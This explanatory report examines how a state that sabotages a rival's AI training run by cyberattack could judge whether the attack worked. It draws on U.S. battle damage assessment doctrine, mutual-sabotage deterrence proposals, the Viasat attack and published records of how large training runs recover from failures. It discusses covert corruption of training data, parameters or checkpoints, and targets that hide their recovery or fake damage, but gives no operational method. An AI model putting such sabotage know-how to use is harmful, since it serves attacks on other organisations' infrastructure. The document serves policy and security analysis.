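# Battle damage assessment after cyber sabotage of an AI training run

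## Why a saboteur needs to know whether the attack worked

Battle damage assessment is an attacker's estimate of what an attack did to the target and to the larger system the target serves. Air forces developed the practice to judge the results of bombing. In recent years, several writers on AI policy have proposed that states sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, each other's most advanced AI projects, often by cyberattack. A state that did so would need the same kind of estimate but would find it harder to make, because a disrupted computation, unlike a collapsed bridge, may leave nothing to photograph.

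Suppose one state (the saboteur) has disrupted a training run for a new AI model at a company in a rival state (the target). The saboteur's operators are fairly sure that the run stopped. The target makes no announcement or complaint, and its plans don't visibly change. A week later, the saboteur's leaders ask how much time they have gained. The operators can't tell from the target's silence whether the answer is six months or an afternoon.

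Leaders who wrongly believe that an attack delayed a rival by six months will spend that time negotiating or catching up, even though the rival never slowed down. If they wrongly believe that the attack failed, they may strike again, perhaps with more force, at a project that was already crippled.

### Battle damage assessment

In the First World War, bombers began to reach targets that their own side could not inspect on the ground, so air forces questioned returning crews and studied what photographs they had. By the Second World War, they were routinely sending aircraft back to photograph the damage. In current U.S. doctrine, assessment is the last phase of the targeting cycle. Commanders set objectives, planners choose targets and match weapons to them, forces attack, and analysts then work out what the attack achieved. They ask whether the weapon had the intended effect, how far that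 effect reached beyond the thing it hit, and whether the attack met the commander's objective. Their answers inform a re-attack recommendation, or advice on whether to strike again.

Military doctrine distinguishes between physical damage to a target, the loss of its function, and the effect on the wider system. A photograph is much better evidence of physical damage than of lost function. Analysts faced this problem in the 1991 Gulf War, when they could not reliably tell targets that were damaged but still usable from those that no longer posed a threat. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a joint team from the United States, Britain and Australia assessed the damage at almost 400 sites across the country. That kind of assessment requires winning the war first, so a state that sabotages a data centre in peacetime will not be able to inspect the site afterwards.

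### What a training run is

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A developer fits them in a training run, which takes weeks or months of computation. The processors work through an enormous body of text and other data in batches. For each batch, the model makes predictions, and the software measures how wrong they are and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This process repeats many thousands of times.

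No single processor could finish a large training run in a useful time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, gives figures that show the scale. Developers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary pieces of arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their peak speed (which the paper calls optimistic), need 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP. At that rate, they would need six years to train DeepSeek-V3. Developers therefore use thousands of chips at once, and the largest data centres hold the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s. The chips have to work in step because each needs results from the others, so one faulty machine can hold up many healthy ones.

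Developers protect themselves by regularly saving copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint holds the model's parameters and whatever else the software needs to resume training. If a run crashes at three o'clock and the last checkpoint was saved at two, the developer loses an hour of computation, plus the time it takes to find the fault and restart.

Most of a training run's value is in files, which can be copied perfectly and stored in another building or country. An attack that halts the machines but leaves the checkpoints alone may therefore destroy very little finished work. Damage that nobody notices for a while can do more harm, because any checkpoint saved in the meantime may also contain the fault, and the engineers then have to work out which checkpoint to go back to.

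After the main run, developers give the model further training, known as post-training, to make it follow instructions and handle particular kinds of task. They then test it and may eventually release it. Outsiders often see only the release. Losing a fortnight in the main run might delay the release by a fortnight, or not at all if the target would have spent that time waiting for something else, such as test results or new chips.

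### Where the idea of sabotage comes from

The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. It starts from the premise that a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, threatens its rivals either way. If the state loses control of the system, everybody is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may gain a lead that nobody can ever close.

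In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a later defence of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that any superpower would threaten to sabotage the project before it could succeed, rather than sit by while this happened. Since each side can do this to the other, each has a reason to hold back, and with some stabilising measures the impulse to sabotage could develop into a system of deterrence. Attacks could range from covert operations that degrade a training run to the physical destruction of data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the risks of an AI race, stresses that the proposers regard physical attack as a last resort.

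If deterrence under MAIM fails, a state that threatened sabotage may have to carry it out, and it will then need to know what the attack did. This is true whatever one thinks of MAIM, which has many critics. Wildeford doubts the whole scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* states the most common complaint in its title.

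A saboteur needs to know quickly whether its attack worked, so that it has time to try again if it didn't. Breakout time is the time a state needs to advance in secret beyond the level of AI that its rivals will tolerate. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that discusses the same arrangement under the name "Threat of Sabotage", the arrangement is stable only if the rivals can detect the attempt and respond within that time. Learning whether the response worked uses up some of it. If the breakout time is three months, and the saboteur needs two to find out that its first attack did nothing, it has one month left for a second.

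The agenda also leaves open whether a state can keep on sabotaging at all. Each attack uses up a method and each side strengthens its defences, so usable methods may run out. A saboteur that attacks again because it could not tell that the first attack had worked has needlessly used up a method it may be unable to replace.

Some proposals for an international agreement on AI also include sabotage as a fast way to enforce the rules. The idea predates MAIM. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, describes an earlier proposal in which the signatories would be willing to bomb a "rogue datacenter" in a country outside the agreement. According to MIRI, such schemes assume that outsiders can monitor AI progress up to some level and interdict it there, and that successful interdiction forestalls smarter-than-human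 systems. Someone therefore has to determine whether the interdiction succeeded.

The closest text on this question is the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Article XII permits "Protective Actions" against a state that is building superintelligence in breach of the rules, whether or not that state has signed. Cyber operations to sabotage AI development come first on the list, ahead of seizing chips and military strikes. The acting state must publish the conditions under which it will stop, and it must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ceased, the target verifiably surrenders or loses its chips, or the acting state itself determines that the threat is over. Each of these is a kind of damage assessment, and under the draft its result determines when the attack must end.

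The draft treaty gives signatories the means to assess damage in one another's territory. Inspectors can demand checkpoints from the larger permitted training runs, and a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for a challenge inspection. A broken chip counts as working until the treaty's technical body has certified its destruction. The coalition has none of these rights against a state that never signed. A saboteur under MAIM also lacks them, because it has no treaty to invoke, and it has to judge the damage from outside.

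### Three difficulties

After an attack, a company can restart its training run from a checkpoint without announcing it, and it has good reasons to keep its repairs quiet. The draft treaty would forbid its members to hide their work from satellites and other remote surveillance, but a target outside a treaty has no such duty and can let the saboteur go on believing that the machines are down. Because of this concealed recovery, the saboteur can rely on evidence that the run stopped for only a short and unknown time.

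The target can also move the training run to another data centre. Even before an attack, the saboteur may be wrong about where the run is. *Against racing to AGI* considers a state that mistakenly believes its opponent is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its efforts. After an attack, the target has a stronger motive to hide them, and its checkpoints make the run easy to move if it has chips elsewhere.

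A target could move a small job to a secret data centre more easily than a large one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that intelligence services can probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At the chip speed the paper assumes, a site of that size could complete a run as large as DeepSeek-V3's in three and a half days, but a run a hundred times larger would take almost a year. A target would therefore struggle to move a very large run to a single secret site, though it might spread the work over several. Post-training can need far less computing power. A job of 10²³ FLOP, the level above which the draft agreement would prohibit post-training, would take 1,000 H100-equivalents little more than a day. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* similarly says that large initial runs might be fairly easy to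 sabotage, but that other states could find it very hard to get warning in time if a little post-training of an existing model is enough to reach a dangerous capability.

The target may also fake damage by showing signs of harm that did not occur. Armed forces have long understated or exaggerated their losses to mislead the enemy. During the Falklands War of 1982, Argentine aircraft attacked British ships at Bluff Cove and killed about fifty people. The British military misled the press into reporting between 400 and 900 killed and wounded, and the false figure may have contributed to the weak resistance that British troops met when they later attacked Port Stanley. An AI developer could have a similar motive, because a rival that thinks the project is ruined has less reason to attack again.

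### What evidence there is

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of one state sabotaging another's frontier training run, so any argument about assessing the damage must rest on analogous cases.

The closest analogues are attacks on weapons programmes. The United States and Israel reportedly collaborated on Stuxnet, malicious software that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also cites the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme. These operations are good evidence of how a secretive state behaves after an attack and how much its enemies learn. They are poorer evidence about recovery, because a destroyed centrifuge, unlike a training run, cannot be restored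 from a saved copy.

Engineering records are the better guide to recovery. Developers have published how often their training runs fail and how they restart them. But those failures came from worn-out hardware and faulty software, so the engineers had no attacker to mislead. The writing on mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) consists of arguments about what states would do. It can help identify what a saboteur would want to know, but it contains no observations of an attack on a training run.

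Training also stops for reasons unrelated to any foreign state. OpenAI paused some of its AI training in August 2026 and said it did so to ensure the technology's safety, according to ABC News's *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). If OpenAI had not told the public, a foreign government that had been trying to disrupt its work that month might well have concluded that its own attack had caused the pause.

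## Physical, functional and system damage

A bomb can wreck the hall of a power station and leave the turbines inside almost untouched. U.S. military analysts therefore judge an attack at three levels. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (CJCSI 3162.02, 2019), which is public, sets out the rules for every service and command. A 2021 revision, CJCSI 3162.02A, kept the basic method but changed how the rules treat cyber operations.

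Battle damage assessment starts by dividing what the enemy has into three levels. A target system is a large enterprise, such as a country's electricity supply. A target is one part of that system, such as a power station, and an element is one part of the target, such as a turbine. Weapons act on elements, but commanders usually care about the system, so analysts have to infer from the elements hit what the enemy can no longer do.

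In AI sabotage, the elements are servers, network equipment and files. The target is the training run, and the system is the rival's whole AI programme.

### Damage and change to an element

In Phase 1, the analyst looks at each place where a weapon struck, decides whether it hit, and grades the damage to the element as a whole, allowing for the chance that the enemy has hidden or exaggerated it. The basic grades are NO DAMAGE, DAMAGED, DESTROYED and UNKNOWN. An appendix adapts them to particular objects, mostly using criteria that can be checked in a photograph. A bunker has SEVERE DAMAGE if less than a third of its roof or side walls has collapsed, and is DESTROYED if more than a third has. For a satellite dish, the analyst estimates what share of the reflective panels is missing.

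When an attack breaks nothing, as many do, the analyst instead makes a change assessment, which covers any change in the element's condition or behaviour. It uses a parallel set of grades: NO CHANGE, CHANGED, DESTROYED and UNKNOWN. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that such effects may be slow to appear and hard to recognise, and that most of the measurable signs may lie outside the target. Analysts are therefore supposed to identify, when planning, other equipment or facilities whose behaviour would reveal the change. If they choose badly, or point the wrong sensors at them, they can miss the change.

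Each Phase 1 finding has a confidence band. CONFIRMED means the analyst is at least 95 percent confident, PROBABLE means 50 to 94 percent, and POSSIBLE means less than 50 percent. The bottom band is so wide that a leader who hears that damage is POSSIBLE can't tell whether the odds are nearly even or close to zero.

The appendix also has an entry for electronic data and information technology systems. Its grades fit a training run better than the general ones do:

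| Grade | Definition in the 2019 instruction | Example in a training run |
|---|---|---|
| NO EFFECT | No apparent or observable effect | The run appears to continue as before |
| MANIPULATED | Some or all of the data or program is intentionally wrong or deceptive | Training data, software or parameters differ from what the developer intended |
| DEGRADED | Capacity falls to a stated percentage for a specific period | The machines work at 45 percent of capacity for two days |
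| DISRUPTED | Capacity falls by 100 percent for a specific period | The run halts for nine hours |
| DESTROYED | The loss is total, permanent and irreparable | Every checkpoint is gone |

An analyst could grade an attack NO EFFECT either because it failed or because the saboteur can't see its results, although a careful analyst would enter UNKNOWN in the second case.

DEGRADED and DISRUPTED include a length of time, which the analyst should give if it is known. An analyst can assess a crater on the day of the strike, but can't say how badly an attack disrupted a training run until the run has restarted or someone has a good estimate of when it will. Operators who saw the machines stop can report that the run was disrupted, but not for how long.

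Under the instruction, a virtual target can count as DESTROYED even if enough time and effort could restore it, provided the damage is "effectively permanent" relative to the aims of the mission. For example, a developer that lost every checkpoint could still retrain the model from the beginning. If retraining took four months, the run would count as destroyed for a saboteur who needed a three-month delay but not for one who needed a year, even though the attack and the lost files were the same.

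### Loss of function

In Phase 2, the analyst assesses whether the target can still do its job. The grades run from NO FUNCTIONAL DAMAGE through LIGHT, MODERATE and SEVERE to FUNCTIONALLY DESTROYED, with separate entries for targets the enemy has abandoned and cases where the damage is unknown. The analyst also estimates the recuperation time, which is how long the enemy needs to restore or replace the lost function, and judges whether the attack accomplished its task.

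The instruction uses the example of a building that runs on a generator to explain the step from Phase 1 to Phase 2. The commander wants to cut the building's power for 24 hours. An aircraft bombs the generator, which stands in the open, and the crater leaves no doubt that the generator is gone, so analysts grade it CONFIRMED DESTROYED. If it was the building's only source of power, they also grade the building FUNCTIONALLY DESTROYED.

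In a second version of the example, analysts know the building has two backup generators but don't know where they are. The bomb, the crater and the Phase 1 grade are unchanged, but the functional damage grade drops to LIGHT because the analysts assume the backups work.

A checkpoint stored in another building is equivalent to a backup generator, as is a second data centre. The saboteur may know that these backups exist but not where they are or what condition they are in. If its analysts follow battle damage assessment doctrine, they will assume that both work until they have evidence otherwise. This is a sensible default for a training run, but it means that the saboteur may have to report light functional damage even when it has excellent evidence about the machines it stopped.

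Assessors can also underestimate the damage. A weapon that explodes inside a bunker will generally destroy the contents, though the outside may show little damage. Similarly, a training run can continue at full speed while the model it produces is spoiled. The servers are healthy and the electricity bill is normal, so an outside observer would see nothing wrong. This would still be serious functional damage, because the purpose of a training run is to produce a usable model. But altered files don't prove that the model is spoiled. The alteration may not affect what the model learns, or the developer may find it and go back to an earlier checkpoint.

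For the task verdict, the analyst compares the damage with what the commander asked for. ACHIEVED means both the functional damage and the recuperation time met or exceeded the goal, and NOT ACHIEVED means they fell short. UNKNOWN means the analyst lacks the information to decide. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of an airfield with severe functional damage that the enemy could repair in one to 24 hours, for which the verdict is TASK NOT ACHIEVED.

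Suppose leaders wanted to stop a training run for thirty days. The operators halt it, and the developer restarts it from a checkpoint nine hours later. The analyst can report CONFIRMED DISRUPTED, and the target lost all function for those nine hours. But the stoppage fell short of thirty days, so the verdict has to be NOT ACHIEVED. An analyst who saw the halt but missed the restart might well have reported success.

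An analyst may reach an UNKNOWN verdict because intelligence is missing, or because they were never told what level of damage the commander wanted. The second could easily happen in a secret operation against an AI company, where the order might be simply to slow the rival down, and nobody could say whether a nine-hour delay satisfies it.

### Damage to the system

In Phase 3, analysts add up the functional damage to all the targets in the system and the indirect effects, then compare the result with their pre-attack analysis of the system. They use every kind of intelligence available. The Defense Intelligence Agency, or whichever organisation is responsible for that target system, does this work because the unit that carried out the attack will rarely know enough.

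Indirect effects can make the system damage smaller or larger than the functional damage suggests. A company whose main run has stopped can put part of the lost time to use by moving its idle engineers and chips to another project. Or it may spend weeks checking all its other systems for tampering, delaying runs that the saboteur never touched. An attack assessed in Phase 2 as a complete failure could therefore still slow the programme, provided the company noticed the attempt.

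Planners agree on two kinds of measures before an operation. Measures of performance show whether the attacking forces carried out their tasks properly, and measures of effectiveness show whether the enemy's behaviour or capability changed as the commander intended. An operation that halts a training run at the planned time does well on performance. But if the rival's next model is still ready on its original date, the operation has achieved nothing on effectiveness, the measure its leaders care about.

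Confidence also falls at each higher level of assessment, though the doctrine doesn't make this obvious. Analysts must attach one of the three confidence bands to their findings on physical damage and change. The functional assessment consists of a damage level, a recuperation time and a task verdict, with no confidence band. A reader who sees CONFIRMED at the top of a report may assume it applies to everything below.

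Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst is 95 percent confident that the attack stopped the servers. If it did, the analyst estimates a 70 percent chance that the training run lost at least a month, and if it lost that much, a 50 percent chance that the whole programme was delayed. The probability that all three happened is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.50, or about 33 percent. The analyst would therefore rate the finding about the servers as CONFIRMED but a programme delay by that route as only POSSIBLE.

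Military training concentrates on Phases 1 and 2. The Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment Course Syllabus* (2026) describes the five-day course in which U.S. officers learn this method. Students practise the first two phases on bunkers, buildings, power stations, fuel depots, radars, and either bridges or airfields. Phase 3 gets a half-hour lesson and one three-hour exercise. This is probably reasonable for most air campaigns, since somebody has to assess every bomb and specialists can assess the system later. A state that sabotages a single training run has one target to assess, and nearly all the difficulty of assessing it lies in Phases 2 and 3.

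### The Viasat attack

The 2022 cyberattack on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat, shows how much the levels of damage can differ. On 24 February, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of the network's modems in Ukraine and across much of Europe. The United States, Britain and the European Union later attributed the attack to Russia.

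The evidence for Phase 1 is unusually good because the outage was public and Viasat published an account of the attack. The attackers overwrote data in the modems' memory, so the modems could no longer reach the network. Viasat found no damage to the satellite and said that the modems could be restored, but it shipped nearly 30,000 new ones to get customers back online quickly. In doctrinal terms, there was no physical damage but a great deal of change. It is harder to say whether the modems were DISRUPTED or DESTROYED, since Viasat could repair them but chose to replace many of them.

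The functional damage depended on what each customer used the modem for. Enercon, a German wind turbine manufacturer, lost its remote link to about 5,800 turbines, but they kept generating electricity. An analyst who counted disabled modems could have measured the loss of remote access accurately but would have been quite wrong to infer a similar loss of power.

Russia's most important target was presumably Ukraine's military, which used the network for some of its communications. The attack's effect on those communications is still disputed. Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, said in March 2022 that it had caused a huge loss of communications at the very beginning of the war. That September he said that he had been misunderstood, and that the armed forces relied mainly on landlines, which had kept working, with the satellite link as a backup.

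If the later account is correct, the Ukrainian military had other means of communication when the network failed. But an official in wartime has reasons to play down a loss, and also reasons to emphasize an enemy's attack when asking for help, so neither statement is conclusive. The attacker had advantages in assessing the damage that the saboteur of a training run would lack. It struck a commercial network whose failure anyone could see, and the victim's supplier explained the attack within weeks. Even so, outsiders never agreed on the system damage.

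The rest of the war offers similar evidence. Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict at Columbia University who has developed a framework for classifying the effects of wartime cyber operations, found that those in Ukraine had not produced systemic effects. Russian operators disrupted many individual targets, but the larger systems that those targets served kept running or failed for other reasons.

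Ukraine's experience is a reason not to assume that a successful intrusion has delayed a whole AI programme, but it is weaker evidence that such a delay can't happen. Ukraine had prepared for years, had foreign help, and could often switch to another network or supplier. A company that trains its largest models in one enormous data centre may have no comparable backup, and losing that site for a long time could hurt the programme badly. How likely this is depends on the company's checkpoints and spare computing power, and we can learn very little about those from a war between armies.

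### Cyber operations in the doctrine

The Cyberspace Assessment Determination Matrix, a table in the 2019 instruction, shows which cyber operations planners have to assess. Analysts must produce a battle damage assessment if an operation is to destroy, damage or permanently manipulate something. For effects that degrade, disrupt or temporarily manipulate something, they can choose whether to file a Cyberspace Temporary Effects Assessment Report. The same rule covers offensive operations and defensive ones that respond with a cyberattack. Information operations that deny the enemy nothing require neither document.

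The Joint Chiefs of Staff don't give a reason for the distinction, but it makes some sense in a conventional campaign. If a cyberattack is supposed to blind a radar for twenty minutes while aircraft fly past, the aircrews will find out whether it worked, and the effect will be over before an analyst can write a report.

The rule fits AI sabotage badly because it makes reports on temporary effects optional. Most attacks that stop a training run would have temporary effects, since developers keep checkpoints. But leaders who order sabotage to gain, say, six months already expect the stoppage to be temporary, and they want to know how long it will last.

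Manipulation appears on both sides of the line. Which side an attack belongs on depends on whether the developer finds the fault and can undo it. The saboteur may be unable to tell, in which case it would need an assessment to find out whether the rule required one.

The 2021 edition removed the matrix, so the published method no longer uses permanence as a cutoff, which is an improvement for cases like this one. It kept reversible states such as DEGRADED, so analysts can still describe an attack whose effects wear off. The removal doesn't show that U.S. forces stopped reporting on temporary effects, because a separate document set the format for those reports.

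The doctrine still has little guidance on how a cyberattack affects function. The 2019 appendix discusses the construction, contents and ventilation of bunkers, and the different consequences for a storage site and a command post. Its guidance on functional damage to electronic data is a single sentence, which notes that recuperation depends heavily on backups and connectivity. That is correct, and may be the most important sentence in the document for a training run, but it doesn't help an analyst find out what backups the enemy has. The Joint Targeting School lists no lesson or exercise on cyber operations or electronic data in its 2026 course, though specialists may well learn about them in courses that are not public.

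Martino (2011), in *Leveraging Traditional Battle Damage Assessment Procedures to Measure Effects*, argued that commanders need a way to tell whether a cyberattack had the desired effect, and looked to the procedures for assessing bomb damage as a model. *Assessment Methodology for Collateral Damage and Military (Dis)Advantage in Cyber Operations* likewise argues that militaries lack the methods and models to assess the effects of their cyber operations. It proposes a method that covers both intended and unintended effects, including those that harm the attacker's own position.

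Such methods can help a saboteur organise what it knows and keep it from forgetting side effects, but they can't supply observations of the target. Without those, even an analyst with a perfect procedure will have to mark most entries UNKNOWN.

### Estimating damage without seeing it

When an analyst can't see the target, the doctrine allows an estimated damage assessment, in which the analyst infers the damage from the weapon. If a mission report confirms that the attack took place, and the weapon usually destroys that kind of target, the analyst can report probable results without a photograph. A commander who is satisfied with the estimate can treat it as final.

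The Joint Chiefs of Staff restrict this procedure to weapons in the Joint Munitions Effectiveness Manual, a reference work that uses tests and past operations to give each weapon's accuracy and its probability of damaging various targets. The restriction may make the procedure less useful to a saboteur, whose operators will often know that they delivered an attack but not what followed. The instruction suggests that a commander might accept estimates for ordinary infrastructure but refuse them for targets connected with weapons of mass destruction, where a mistake would be more serious. A state that sees a rival's AI programme as a threat to its survival would probably apply the stricter standard to it.

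Even with a well-tested weapon, analysts may claim only the lowest level of confidence. In the instruction's example, a weapon has a 75 percent probability of damage, and analysts report POSSIBLE SEVERE DAMAGE. POSSIBLE normally means less than 50 percent, so the label is more cautious than the weapon's record. That caution seems right, because the record is an average over many attacks and the analyst has seen nothing of the attack being assessed.

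Militaries have data on a bomb's effects because factories make thousands of copies and crews drop them on test ranges and in wars. U.S. commands send their strike logs and damage reports to a technical group, which uses them to check the manual on weapon effects. A saboteur may get only one use out of a cyber tool built for one company's computers, and even if the tool is used again, the next target will have different machines and software.

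A short record of successful trials is weak evidence that a tool is reliable. If a tool has worked in its only trial, that result rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only true success rates below 5 percent. Three successes in three trials rule out rates below about 37 percent. To show at the same confidence that a tool works at least 95 percent of the time, a tester would need 59 successes in a row. These figures assume that the trials resemble the real attack, which is roughly true of bombs tested against concrete roofs.

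Attackers can run more trials by building a copy of the target. Israel reportedly tested Stuxnet on centrifuges like the ones at Iran's enrichment plant before the attack. The Pentagon group responsible for the munitions manual has also worked on a cyber counterpart, which would collect test results for different tools. Either approach would give an analyst better evidence than the operators' opinion of their own work.

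Both are harder when the target keeps changing. A centrifuge design stays the same for years, but an AI developer may replace its chips, training software and the model itself between one large run and the next, and often changes the software during a run. A test on last year's system would therefore be a poor guide to this year's. Few states would set aside tens of thousands of scarce AI chips as a test range, and a small copy may fail and recover differently from a large one. Results from real operations would be more convincing, but secrecy limits how widely agencies share them, and the 2019 rule didn't require any report on operations with temporary effects.

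A replica also leaves out the rival's engineers. The saboteur can use its own staff to play them, but it has to guess which checkpoints they would have, how quickly they would notice the fault, and whether their managers would give them another data centre. A long series of tests might justify a Phase 1 estimate that the machines had stopped, but it couldn't show how long the rival would take to restart them.

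## How quickly a training run can recover

Large training runs break down every few hours, and developers have become very good at restarting them. Developers' published records suggest that a run that merely stops can often resume within minutes. These records are less useful for estimating recovery time after an attack that damages the model and goes unnoticed for weeks.

### Recuperation time

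Under U.S. doctrine, analysts give a minimum and a maximum recuperation time, which allows for what they don't know about the enemy's spare parts and repair crews.

A target may also regain part of its function long before the rest. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a target that needs 30 days to recover fully but regains half its capacity in 3. Neither figure measures how much work the target lost. If it produced nothing for 3 days, ran at half capacity for the next 27, and then returned to normal, it would lose 3 + 13.5 = 16.5 days of output. Counting all 30 days as lost would nearly double the damage, while counting only the first 3 would miss most of it.

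When an attack damages several parts of a target, the recovery time depends on how the target uses them. If the target needs all of them, the parts are in series, and it can't resume until the slowest repair is done. If any one of them can do the whole job, they are in parallel, and the fastest repair is enough for the target to resume.

A training run needs electricity, cooling, chips, a network and a usable checkpoint all at once, so these are in series. If the network takes two hours to fix and the storage takes nine, engineers who can work on both at once will have the run back in nine hours. A small team that has to fix one after the other will need eleven. Two data centres that could each host the entire run are in parallel. If one needs 40 days of repairs and the other can take over in two, the run can resume in two days.

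Many real systems fall in between, because each part can do some of the work but not all of it. In these systems, the run resumes after the fastest repair and returns to full speed after the slowest. The doctrine's figures of 3 days and 30 days describe a target of this kind.

### How often large runs stop

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 16,384 chips. Over 54 days, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for purposes such as firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 percent of them. The run still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training. Staff had to do significant manual work only three times, and software handled everything else. Even if interruptions account for all the lost time, they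 averaged less than 17 minutes each.

A year later, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reported an even better result. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month run on 9,600 chips that spent up to 97 percent of its time on productive training. To recover from a failure, the software has to notice the fault, find the faulty machine, replace it, reload the last checkpoint, and repeat the work done since that checkpoint. These steps happen in sequence, so their times add up.

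Most faults at ByteDance produced a clear error message. The software typically detected them in about a minute and found the machine responsible in 2 to 15 minutes. ByteDance kept a few tested spare machines on standby so a run didn't have to wait for a replacement. Once the system had located the fault, restarting took an average of 93 seconds for the most common type of error and 10 seconds for a fault in a chip's memory.

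More than a tenth of incidents produced no such message. In one case, a run hung, and engineers took over an hour and a half to work out why. The time to find a fault therefore varies much more than the time to fix it.

ByteDance has also nearly eliminated the work lost when a training run crashes. Developers have commonly saved checkpoints every 30 minutes or every 100 training steps, because saving more often slowed the run. ByteDance's system saves one after every step, keeps copies in the memory of other machines, and slows training by less than 1 percent.

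Google reduced the time lost to failures by continuing the run without the failed chips. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's report on that family of models, Google trained them on several groups of 8,960 chips spread over multiple data centres, and hardware failures interrupted the work several times an hour. When some chips fail, the software drops the block they belong to and carries on with the rest. This takes tens of seconds, whereas waiting for healthy machines used to take ten minutes or more. The run then continues at about 97 percent of normal speed until the missing block returns.

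Engineers call the rate of useful training progress goodput. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports goodput of 93 percent for Gemini 2.5 and 97 percent for the smaller Gemini 1.0. The Gemini 2.5 figure slightly overstates new progress. Google's chips were computing 93.4 percent of the time, but about 4.5 percent of the steps they computed repeated earlier work, so new progress took up roughly 89 percent of the run.

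### Larger runs

A run with more chips fails more often. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses Meta's failure record for Llama 3 to calculate a rate of one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a run on 100,000 chips would fail every half hour. Meta itself estimates one failure every 18 minutes at that scale.

Restarting also takes longer with more chips. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) found that reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full restart took up to ten minutes. If a run fails every 18 minutes and needs ten to recover, it has eight left for training, or 44 percent of its time. A similar job on 32,000 chips had spent 95 to 97 percent of its time training.

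Meta's team divided the chips into groups of several thousand, called replicas. Each replica trains on a share of the data, and the replicas regularly combine their results. If a chip fails, only its own replica has to restart. The run then stalls for about three minutes instead of ten, and useful training time rises to 80 percent. The chips within a replica are still in series, but the replicas are roughly in parallel, although losing one slows the run down. Meta found no significant loss of model quality, but it tested this on only 256 chips and extrapolated.

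Researchers are still shortening restarts. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that recovery with existing methods took 88 seconds on 64 chips, including 53 seconds spent repeating lost work. The paper's system avoids most of this delay by keeping the state of the training run in the machine's memory when the training program crashes. On clusters of up to 72 chips, it recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best alternatives. But if the hardware fails, the run has to fall back on ordinary checkpoints.

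Some developers recover less smoothly. Reflection, which released its first model in November 2026, reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its main training run lasted 21.9 days, had a goodput of 77.0 percent, and needed 103 recoveries. Half of these restarted the run in less than 9.7 minutes. But that goodput means the run lost about five days, or more than an hour per recovery. The difference presumably comes from repeated work and a few long stoppages. A saboteur's analyst who knew only the typical restart time would badly underestimate how much time Reflection lost to failures.

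All these companies were recovering from faults they had planned for. ByteDance assumes that machines fail independently when it decides how many spares to keep, so a job with 1,024 machines gets only four. An attack that disabled a hundred machines at once would use up the spares, and the company would have to find and prepare more replacements the ordinary way, which is slower.

Engineers who find an intruder may be unwilling to restart the run until they know what the intruder touched, a delay that records of ordinary faults don't include. Those records suggest that recovery from an attack that stops a run without destroying hardware or checkpoints probably takes at least minutes or hours. The maximum is much harder to estimate, since it may depend on how long a security investigation takes and how nervous the company's managers are.

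### A crash and a hidden fault

Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every hour, and a crash takes three hours to repair. The crash could come at any point in the hour, so on average it destroys half an hour of work, which brings the total loss to about 3.5 hours. Saving every minute would reduce the loss only to about three hours, because most of it is repair time.

Corruption can cost far more, because engineers who find it late may have to discard everything since it began.

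Suppose a developer discovers the sabotage 20 days after it began, then spends five days working out what happened and which checkpoint is still sound. By the time the developer restarts from that checkpoint, it has lost 20 days of work and five days of diagnosis, or 25 days in all.

The developer may be able to redo the work faster than it did the first time, because it can use software it has improved since. At 1.5 times the original speed, 20 days of work takes 13.3 days. With the five days of diagnosis, the loss falls to about 18 days. This speed-up is optimistic but possible. ByteDance kept improving its software during two long runs, and by the end it was using its chips 1.25 times as efficiently as at the start in one run and 1.58 times as efficiently in the other.

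The loss could also be larger, because the calculation assumes that the developer kept a checkpoint from just before the fault. If the last sound checkpoint is four days older, the developer has to redo those four days too, and if it has deleted all the sound checkpoints, it has to start from the beginning.

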